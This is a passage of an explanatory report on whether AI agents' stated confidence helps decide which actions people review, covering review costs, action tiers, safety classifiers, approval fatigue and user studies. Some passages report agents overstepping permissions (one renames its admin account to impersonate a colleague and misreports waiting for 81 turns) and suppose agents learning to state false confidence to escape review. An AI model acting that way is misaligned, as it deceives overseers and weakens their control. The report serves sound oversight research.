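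### Why software is harder

Confidence appears to be much less useful for choosing which software changes to review than for choosing which answers to review. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?* describes a test of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,004 decisions from four benchmarks. Three consisted of questions about school mathematics, academic subjects and common misconceptions. The fourth, SWE-bench Verified, required the models to fix problems in real software. Confidence was a meaningful signal on the questions but had little value on the software. The study is small, averaging about 250 decisions per model on each benchmark, and its author trusts the difference between domains more than the exact figures.

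Stronger models did little better in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, where GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of its tasks and its confidence in the finished changes had an AUROC of 0.58. Suppose a team wants 80% of the tasks done correctly and its reviewers can correct 90% of the flawed changes they receive and leave 90% of the sound ones correct. If they picked changes at random, they would have to review 82% of the tasks. Reviewing the least confident changes first would reduce that only to 78%, assuming the same bell curves as before. Even with a perfect ranking, they would have to review 50%, because the agent fails so often.

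The mix of tasks may explain some of the difference between the results on questions and on software. If stated confidence mostly tracks difficulty, as Xia and colleagues' results suggested, it can still rank answers usefully when a test mixes easy and hard questions. Difficulty varies less on a benchmark made up mostly of hard repairs, so confidence would be less useful for ranking there.

A software change can also fail because of something it leaves out. One task in the same experiment was to make a library catalogue, OpenLibrary, return an extra identifier for each book. The agent added the identifier to the list of fields the program fetches. A model reviewing the change gave it an 85% chance of being correct, because it matched how the program handled similar identifiers. A second review, told to look for bugs, found that the code that prepares the output would still drop the new field,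 and lowered the estimate to 25%. The change did fail. The added line was correct, so a reviewer who read only that line had no reason to doubt the change.

Across the three models, 72% of failed changes received at least 70% confidence. The instructions to look for bugs reduced that share to 45% but, as noted earlier, did not clearly improve the ranking. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* uses a different signal, an estimate of uncertainty at each step based on information the model's interface returns. It reports that having the agent correct itself where uncertainty was high increased the share of tasks it completed, but this doesn't show that the signal would help a person choose which finished changes to check.

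Software teams can also use automatic tests to decide which changes need human review, but this signal has limits too. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI agents, maintainers of the software judged agent-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

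Studies that judge changes by test results will count many as successes that a maintainer would reject, so a low AUROC may partly reflect incorrect labels. A team that accepts every change that passes its tests also still needs a way to find the half that a maintainer would reject. Confidence would be most useful for this, but none of these experiments measures how well it ranks changes that have already passed.

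Reviewers may also miss errors in software. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's work, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. If review of such changes succeeds in 60% of cases instead of 90%, a team whose agent is right 35% of the time cannot get 80% of changes right by reviewing at random, even if it reviews every change.

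## Does low confidence point to the risky actions?

Low confidence points to actions that are likely to be wrong, which need not be the ones that would do the most damage. The reliability relation in the previous section counts every wrong case as one failure, whatever it costs. To rank actions by risk, the shop also needs to know how much it would lose if an action were wrong:

expected loss = chance of error × loss if the action is wrong

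Suppose the refund agent is 70% confident in an edit to an internal note, where a mistake would cost about $10 of someone's time. It is 98% confident in deleting the record of a large business customer, where a mistake would cost $50,000. If both confidence figures are accurate, the expected losses are 0.3 × $10 = $3 and 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000. A reviewer who started with the action with the lowest confidence would check the note first.

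The deletion would remain the riskier action at almost any confidence the agent could state. Although the note is 15 times as likely to be wrong, a wrong deletion would cause 5,000 times the loss. The note would be riskier only if confidence in the deletion were above 99.994%, and stated confidence is far too coarse to make that distinction. Stated confidence is more useful for choosing among actions with similar losses, such as fifty refunds of about $60 each.

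The shop should set the loss figures, because they reflect what it values rather than what the agent knows. In *CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, the operator fills in a table of losses, such as 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. The model supplies only the probabilities.

### When a check pays

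Checking an action is worthwhile when

chance of error × loss × chance that the reviewer catches the error > cost of the check

The table applies this rule to three actions, assuming that a check costs $15 and reviewers catch 60% of errors.

| Action | Confidence | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Value of a check | A check pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a note | 70% | $10 | $3 | $1.80 | Never pays |
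| Refund a kettle | 90% | $60 | $6 | $3.60 | 42% |
| Delete a record | 98% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $600 | 0.05% |

Checking the note would cost more than it saved even if the edit were certain to be wrong. The deletion needs a check unless the agent is right more than 99.95% of the time. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar cut-off, under which the agent hands a decision to a person if its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error). This assumes that the person always gets it right.

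The catch rate can change the order of the review queue because a check is useful only if it can change the outcome. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) applies this idea to written answers. It credits a review policy only for errors that a rule set in advance shows to be repairable.

The catch rate also depends on how long the reviewer looks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer needs about four and a half minutes to reach a 60% catch rate. Suppose an error takes 10 minutes to fix if a reviewer finds it and wastes 600 minutes if nobody does. With the same κ, checking saves time only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85% of the work is wrong.

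In this model, a reviewer loses more time by trusting the agent too much than by trusting it too little. When errors are common, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses about 34 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors. A reviewer who believes it is ten times its true value loses about 7 minutes. Agents usually overstate their confidence, so a team that accepts their figures without adjustment will tend to trust them too much.

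Expected loss is not enough to judge every action by. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, holds that a prohibited or irreversible harm is not acceptable just because its expected value is small. A shop might therefore forbid its agent to export the customer database, however confident the agent is.

### Lists, tiers and a separate judge

The simplest alternative to relying on confidence is a fixed list of actions that always need approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising web agents, has developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides whether "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, need it.

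A list can miss harm that depends on what the agent enters into a tool. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. The shop's tool for editing notes might also let the agent erase one. Users can weaken a list too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had created rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and that most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run.

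Tiers classify actions by their effects. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades them by whether the earlier state can be restored, whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own data, and whether the action gives someone new access. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define five classes of reversibility, with read-only actions at the bottom and disclosures to outsiders at the top. An action counts as exactly reversible only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An address change in the shop meets these conditions until a courier collects a parcel with the wrong label.

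Successfully undoing an agent's action can still do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, deleting a table that an agent had created returned the database to its original state but also erased a row that someone else had since added.

People also disagree about the tiers. One of the two authors rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and matched the draft classification on 75. Most of the other ratings were stricter than the draft. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged whether 125 agent actions were risky had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Unless someone adds amounts to the tiers, refunds of $5 and $5,000 may also be in the same tier.

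Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules for pausing actions for approval to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 of these, they could identify the action that carried out an attack. Their own rule would have paused all 29 actions, while a rule that paused every write would have paused 18. Their rule caught the other 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak of data the agent had already read. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests and the write rule 1,895, so classifying actions more finely didn't reduce the reviewers' work. A rule that paused only severe actions would have triggered 1,087 requests but paused only 9 of the 29 attack actions.

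Blocking irreversible actions can stop an agent from doing its job. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that blocks any change with no good way to undo it, according to a set of hand-written rules. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, only one of six models scored higher with the gate, and the strongest model's score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. On the airline tasks, four of the six scored higher. Using a separate model to judge each action, instead of the gate, led to higher scores for five of the six models on retail tasks but lower scores for all six on airline tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm either method prevented.

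A separate model can consider both the action and the user's request. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval, and a classifier checks most other actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorize overwriting the project's history.

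| Method | What it uses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The agent's estimate that it is right | The size of the loss, and errors the agent doesn't suspect |
| Fixed list | The type of action | Harmful details, and new tools |
| Tiers | Whether the effect is reversible and whom it reaches | The chance of error, the amount, and false assumptions about recovery |
| Separate judge | The request and the proposed action | Facts outside its view, and the limits of the user's consent |

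### Confidence against consequence

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, compared these kinds of ranking in a simulation. Each run had 20 actions. On average, 58% only read data, 28% made reversible changes and 14% made irreversible ones. Each action had a chance of failure and a consequence from 0 to 1, and the ranking methods used noisy estimates of both. The highest-ranked actions got the strongest safeguard available, which was human approval for serious irreversible actions, a trial run for reversible ones and an automatic check for the rest. Every ranking used the same amount of computation. In the table, an error is serious if its consequence was at least 0.45.

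| Actions ranked by | Runs with a serious error | Average harm per run | Runs without any error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 32.8% | 0.428 | 29.5% | 0% |
| Chance of failure | 14.8% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.4% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Chance of failure × consequence | 5.8% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |

Ranking by chance of failure produced the most runs without any error, but far more serious errors than the other two rankings. Ranking by chance of failure multiplied by consequence did the least harm overall. Ranking by consequence alone led to slightly fewer serious errors because it concentrated on them, but it let more small ones through.

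The better rankings sent about twice as many actions to a person, and the simulation assumes that human approval removes 96% of failures. Real reviewers may do much worse. But ranking by the product also halved the average harm among accepted actions in a test without safeguards. Harm was only 10% lower than when actions were ranked by consequence alone, so most of the useful information was in the consequence estimate. Zhang, Shen and their co-authors chose the distributions of failures and consequences themselves, and an organization whose actions all have similar consequences would gain more from confidence.

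An experiment with real models also suggests that a simple rule can prevent most needless corrections. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. Holding back irreversible actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again reduced these needless corrections by about 72%. Applying the same rule only when a detector found warning signs reduced them by about 74%.

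### Errors made with high confidence

The hardest errors to find are those in which the agent is confident and the action looks ordinary. Suppose a shop's agent refunds $60 to the wrong customer with 97% confidence. The refund ranks low for review whether the queue is sorted by confidence or by risk, since its apparent expected loss is only $1.80. If 900 refunds a month look like this and 4% are wrong, the shop loses $2,160 on 36 bad refunds that no one checked.

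*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on users' own devices. It found that the model's confident errors looked just like its confident correct answers, but that repeated sampling helped to tell them apart.

A second reader may also notice evidence that the agent ignored. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

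An agent's stated confidence gives no protection when the agent is wrong about what it is allowed to do. An agent that wrongly believes it may delete a record can be confident in the deletion and carry it out perfectly. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Asking the agent how confident it was would not have revealed that the task gave it no permission to rename accounts.

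Self-reports also don't protect against an agent whose training has rewarded concealment. If an agent earned more reward when reviewers left its work alone, it could learn to state high confidence in the actions they would have stopped. Similarly, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the auto-mode classifier because they could lead the classifier to a wrong decision. Limits on the agent's access and checks that ignore its own account work whether or not it reports honestly.

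### Random checks and planted errors

If staff check only low-confidence actions, they never learn how often the others are wrong. They can estimate this by also checking a random sample of the accepted actions. Suppose staff check 200 randomly chosen refunds for which the agent stated at least 95% confidence, and find six errors. The observed error rate is 3%, but if staff catch only 60% of errors, the true rate is probably about 5%.

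The shop can measure the catch rate by planting errors, such as a proposed refund to the wrong account, and making sure they can't take effect. It should also count how often reviewers reject correct work because, as *R-BED* points out, a reviewer who blocks everything is not an effective control.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the 13.6% figure may not apply to careful reviewers elsewhere. But the result shows why the catch rate needs to be measured. For an action with a 10% chance of losing $1,000, a check is worth $60 if reviewers catch 60% of errors, but $13.60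 if they catch 13.6%, which is less than the $15 it costs.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In Lijo's experiment, described below, AI reviewers caught 89% of the planted errors that put another company's figure in a report, leaving a visible duplicate. They caught only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of planted errors.

A shop can also use random checks to decide when to stop reviewing. After k checks without an error, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ k. Reviewing deletions is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls to 0.05%, so the shop would need about 6,000 clean checks before stopping, or 10,000 if reviewers notice only 60% of errors. Few shops delete that many records, so it makes sense to keep requiring approval for every deletion.

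### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo also tested how an AI reviewer responds to a stated error rate. The experiment, from October 2026, used 540 separate sessions in which models drafted or reviewed short financial briefs. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up each of the nine lines needed to verify a brief. It was told that each look-up would take 3 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours. Checking all nine lines would therefore take 27 minutes and save time on average if the error rate was above 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%.

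In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. In 96% of them, the reviewer checked either none of the brief's nine lines or all of them. It checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews with a stated rate of 2%, and it always checked everything when the rate was 10% or more. Partial checks were rare, even though a single look-up caught about a third of the planted errors in another part of the experiment.

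Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the reviewer had the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the instructions counted the missed errors as a loss of 135 minutes.

Lijo tested one model, so the result is not evidence about how people review. Lijo also wrote the costs into the model's instructions, so the sharp switch may just show that the model followed them. The result still matters to a company that uses one AI system to check another, because an overconfident agent could stop its own work from being checked. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the figure unverified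 and then checked nothing.

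## What do reviewers do with an agent's stated uncertainty?

Suppose the refund agent sends a refund for approval with the note "70% confident: the order contains two kettles". The reviewer may trust the agent less, spend longer on the case, or notice that the customer complained about the other kettle. These outcomes don't always go together. A reviewer can distrust the agent and still approve the refund, or spend five extra minutes checking the wrong thing. Chatrath and colleagues had to assume how well reviewers do, and the savings calculated earlier depend on that assumption.

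None of the user studies described here measured how many errors people caught when shown an agent's confidence in its own actions. Some studies attached uncertainty to answers, image labels or pieces of code, while others had people check an agent's work with no stated confidence.

### Doubt in words and numbers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedging with 404 online participants. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw an AI search engine's answer to each question, and four of the eight answers were wrong. In two of these groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned hedges to questions at random, so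 a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong.

| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Wish to use the AI (1–5) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 | 2.13 |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 | 2.10 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 | 2.03 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | 1.57 |

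First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by nine points and made them less willing to use the AI. These hedges had no significant effect on how long people took or how capable and honest they thought the AI was. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, none significant in this comparison. People without the AI did at least as well as any group that had it, which is unsurprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

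Random hedges improved accuracy, which may seem odd. The next table shows how often participants answered correctly, depending on whether the AI was right and whether it hedged.

| Type of hedge | AI right: no hedge → hedge | AI wrong: no hedge → hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

Hedges led people to reject more of the AI's answers, both wrong and right. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. The break-even rule for inserted doubt applies here too, so first-person hedges raise overall accuracy only if more than 3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 8.4) = 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. The threshold for impersonal hedges is 43%. About half of the hedged answers in the experiment were wrong, so even random hedges could help. A refund agent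 that is right 97% of the time would have to place its hedges much better than chance for them to help. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

The first-person hedges also seem to have affected how people handled answers without hedges. People who saw these hedges got 74% of the unhedged questions right and 76% of the hedged ones, while people who never saw a hedge got 64% right. Seeing occasional hedges may have made people more careful throughout. That would help accuracy, but a shop that wants staff to concentrate on twenty doubtful refunds also needs the hedges to direct their attention to those refunds.

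Participants inferred different causes from the two wordings. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's own limits (21% against 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%). This could matter for the refund agent. "It's unclear which kettle broke" is the accurate way to describe an ambiguous request, but reviewers may scrutinize it less than "I'm not sure which kettle broke".

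A hedge can also prompt people to check other sources. In the first-person group, the share who reported searching the internet rose from 23% on unhedged answers to 34% on hedged ones. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) studied the use of expressed doubt to prompt checking, in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that phrases like "I'm not sure" motivate people to verify an answer, and report positive effects on user experience.

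People who used the agent's explanation to verify its output reported less trust and reliance than those who checked its sources, but found the process smoother. These findings are about trust and experience, so they don't show which group caught more errors. For a refund, I would still send the reviewer to the customer's message and the order record, because the agent's explanation may repeat its mistake.

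Reviewers of agents are more likely to see uncertainty as a number than as a hedge in words. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) tested numbers with an image classifier, a simpler system than a language model. The 201 participants identified plants and animals in 32 photographs, first alone and then with a ranked list of labels. About half also saw a probability and a coloured bar beside each label.

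The probabilities raised accuracy from 52% to 57%. They did not significantly change people's confidence. Both groups spent about ten seconds on each image and rated the classifier equally trustworthy. However, a person who always took the classifier's first label would have scored 59%, so even with the probabilities, people did worse overall than the classifier alone.

Readers may also come away with a different level of confidence from the model's own. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares the two for three language models. People's confidence in the answers was generally less well calibrated than the models' confidence. The researchers then applied a rule that chose the type of explanation according to the model's confidence. The gap in calibration narrowed for all three models, and so did the gap in separating right answers from wrong ones.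 The evidence for the second improvement was very strong for two models and moderate for the third. (The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, were above 100 for two models and 6.5 for the other.)

Wording that matches an agent's stated confidence helps a reader understand the agent, but it also passes on the agent's overconfidence. If the agent states 95% confidence in refund decisions that are right 70% of the time, the matching phrase would be "I'm almost certain". A shop should use its own records of how often such decisions were right to correct the number before turning it into words.

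### Marking the doubtful parts

A reviewer who knows that work is doubtful still has to find the mistake in it. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tried to help reviewers find mistakes by highlighting parts of the code. Thirty programmers each completed three short tasks, starting from faulty code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. They had up to ten minutes per task and could run automatic tests.

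Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on the tokens Codex had given a low probability, and once with highlights on the tokens a programmer was likely to edit. To identify likely edits, the researchers had given the same code to other programmers and marked every token that at least four out of six changed. They set the cut-off for low probability so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

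| Outcome | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers finished significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted. The gain over no highlights was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could easily be due to chance in a study this small. The result is therefore stronger evidence that highlighting likely edits saves time than that it helps programmers catch errors. The ten-minute limit probably hid some of the time saved.

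A token's probability and its likelihood of being edited measure different things. A token often has a low probability because the model had several equally good options, such as different names for a new variable. A token is likely to be edited when leaving it in place would make the program fail. The model can also give a high probability to a wrong token. In one task, Codex used keywords that don't exist in Python and gave the function the wrong name, and the low-probability highlights didn't mark these errors.

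In another task, Codex's code had to write a number in base 7, but it added an unwanted zero to every result. The likely-edit highlight covered only that zero. The low-probability highlights covered ordinary words such as "class", "if" and "return", which were correct.

If the shop's software used token probabilities to decide what to highlight, it might mark the greeting in a message to the customer, because a greeting can be worded in many ways, and leave a wrong order number unmarked. Stated confidence is closer to what a reviewer needs, because the developer can ask the agent how confident it is in the order number. But Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test stated confidence, and an agent may be as confident in a wrong number as in the right one.

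The edit signal had an advantage that no ordinary tool would have, because people had already corrected the same code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general version on records of programmers' edits. A shop could more simply count how often staff change each field in a proposed action. If they correct the order number in 8% of refunds and the amount in 1%, the form could highlight the order number whenever a customer has several similar orders.

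### Checking an agent's work without stated confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how the display of an agent's work affects how well people find errors. The display did not include the agent's confidence. They ran three studies, each with twelve participants, using Magentic-UI, a system for supervising web agents.

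In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

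The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a written explanation with links to screenshots. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers recognized | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
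| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of this variation. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because the plan can be sensible even if the agent misread a page while carrying it out. For example, a refund agent that finds the customer, opens an order and issues a refund has followed a reasonable process even if it refunded the wrong kettle.

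The third study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). Accuracy rose by 0.18 standard deviations, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not regard as a meaningful effect. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the agent's answer was 0.85 standard deviations higher than before. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but it gives reason to worry that a clearer display can make people more certain of wrong answers.

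A list of assumptions conveys some of an agent's uncertainty without using a number. "Assumed that the newer kettle broke" gives a reviewer something specific to check, which "70%" does not. The ticks are less reliable, because the researchers in the second study ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, even if it had not. A real display built from the agent's own account would have the same weakness.

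*Looks Fine to Me* shows in more detail where checking fails. Its 36 participants, who also saw no stated confidence, used an agent to write short Python programs. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the provided tests didn't catch. The participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions. The table shows what happened in the 71 tasks with such a defect.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
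|---|---|
| Did more than run the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Obtained evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In 36 of the 71 tasks, the participant never obtained the evidence that would have exposed the defect, even though almost everyone did some extra checking. In one task, a billing program should have subtracted refunds from a member's total but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

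The participants' own confidence didn't indicate when they had missed a defect. In 79% of the tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, although part of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but the beginners weren't correspondingly less confident.

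Nobody has tested whether stated confidence would have helped here. If the agent had given 70% confidence in the billing program with no explanation, people might have done more of the general checking they were already doing. If it had said it was unsure how to treat refunds, they might have run the right test. The largest drop in the table is between people who checked at all and people who checked something relevant, so I expect a written explanation to help more than a number, provided the agent suspects the right problem.

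### Overreliance on unflagged work

Flagging some actions can make the others look safe. Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds for a shop and gets 20 wrong. It flags 30 refunds as uncertain, including 12 of the wrong ones. Without flags, a reviewer catches half the errors, or 10. With flags, she checks the 30 flagged refunds more carefully and catches 75% of their errors, but skims the rest and catches only 25%. The total is 9 + 2 = 11, so the flags help a little. If she caught only 10% of the errors in the unflagged refunds, the total would fall to 9.8, slightly worse than without flags.

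This is a form of *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. One participant in the hedging experiment explained, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." The group results don't show a clear effect, however. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw a hedge answered 33% of the questions correctly. On wrong answers without a hedge, the group with impersonal hedges also got 33% right, and the group with first-person hedges got 44% right. The lack of a hedge did not make people worse at rejecting wrong answers, at least over eight questions with hedges placed at random. People who had learned from weeks of use that a hedge usually meant an error might trust unhedged answers more.

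The evidence from highlighting is also unclear. Programmers changed 13% of the unmarked tokens when likely edits were highlighted, compared with 21% of all tokens when nothing was highlighted. But the 21% includes the faulty tokens that would have been highlighted, so the lower figure may only mean that the unmarked tokens needed fewer edits. The base 7 task shows how highlighting could lead reviewers to miss an error. Deleting the highlighted zero made the code pass every test, but the program still failed in one unusual case that neither the highlight nor the tests covered.

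Passing tests can reassure people in the same way as the absence of an uncertainty flag. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them from the authors' own company, about how they supervise coding agents. Some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This is often sensible if the tests or flags miss few serious errors, but flags based on low confidence miss the errors an agent makes confidently.

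### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they act. People can see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, and that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

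A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests. Another reviewer with the same approval rate may have rejected some safe requests, so measuring attention requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, described earlier, testers blocked only about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the earlier example of a possible $1,000 loss, a check that costs $15 would therefore be worth about $17 at the start of a session and $5 later on. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

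Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight wears down the abilities it depends on. A person who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at the task, loses track of what the agent is doing, and so is badly prepared to step in when needed. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on people's responses, so careless approvals could reward behaviour that a careful reviewer would have stopped. They base their argument on broader research on automation and did not test it on people who review agents.

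*Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence that reviewers' attention fades quickly. When a hidden defect came directly after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. This evidence is weak because the second figure comes from only six people and the hidden defects differed in difficulty. If the pattern holds, sorting a review queue by confidence could help keep reviewers alert as well as save time, because they would meet real errors more often. But it would also leave them less alert during random checks of high-confidence actions, where errors are rare.

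### Design responses

The most direct way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for fewer approvals. A *sandbox* lets an agent work in an isolated space where its mistakes can do little damage, but Anthropic finds it laborious to maintain because each new capability needs its own configuration. The auto-mode classifier described earlier replaces most requests with an automatic check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Anthropic did not assign the modes at random, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

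Companies can also ask people to approve several steps at once. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors in them, because they may reject a plan when they prefer another approach. For the shop, one request that reads "refund the newer kettle and change the delivery address" may get more thought than four requests to look up, open, refund and edit. But approving a plan doesn't check how the agent carries it out. Mitchell and colleagues point to experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

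Other proposals are meant to make the remaining reviews more careful. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction at important points, rotating reviewers before they tire, and training them to recognize fatigue. They also point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. The shop could therefore show the reviewer the customer's message and both kettles, and reveal the agent's choice only after the reviewer has chosen one. This would take longer, so it makes more sense for large refunds than for every $60 one.

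Reviewers also care about the form of the signal. The programmers in the highlighting study preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought could distract them and slow them down. They wanted marks small enough to locate an error, some explanation of the uncertainty, and control over how much the tool highlighted. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests a different aid, a list of the requirements that the passing tests did not cover. Preferences are weak evidence of whether an aid helps reviewers catch errors, as shown by the participants who became more confident in the answers they got wrong.

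A shop could measure the effect on its own staff by planting errors, as described earlier, and randomly assigning half the reviewers to see the agent's confidence and explanation. It could then compare how many errors each group catches, separately for low-confidence and high-confidence refunds. This would show whether the information improves review and whether it makes staff careless about high-confidence refunds. The shop should also record how long reviews take and how many valid refunds reviewers reject.

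## What does the evidence show in medicine and other high-stakes work?

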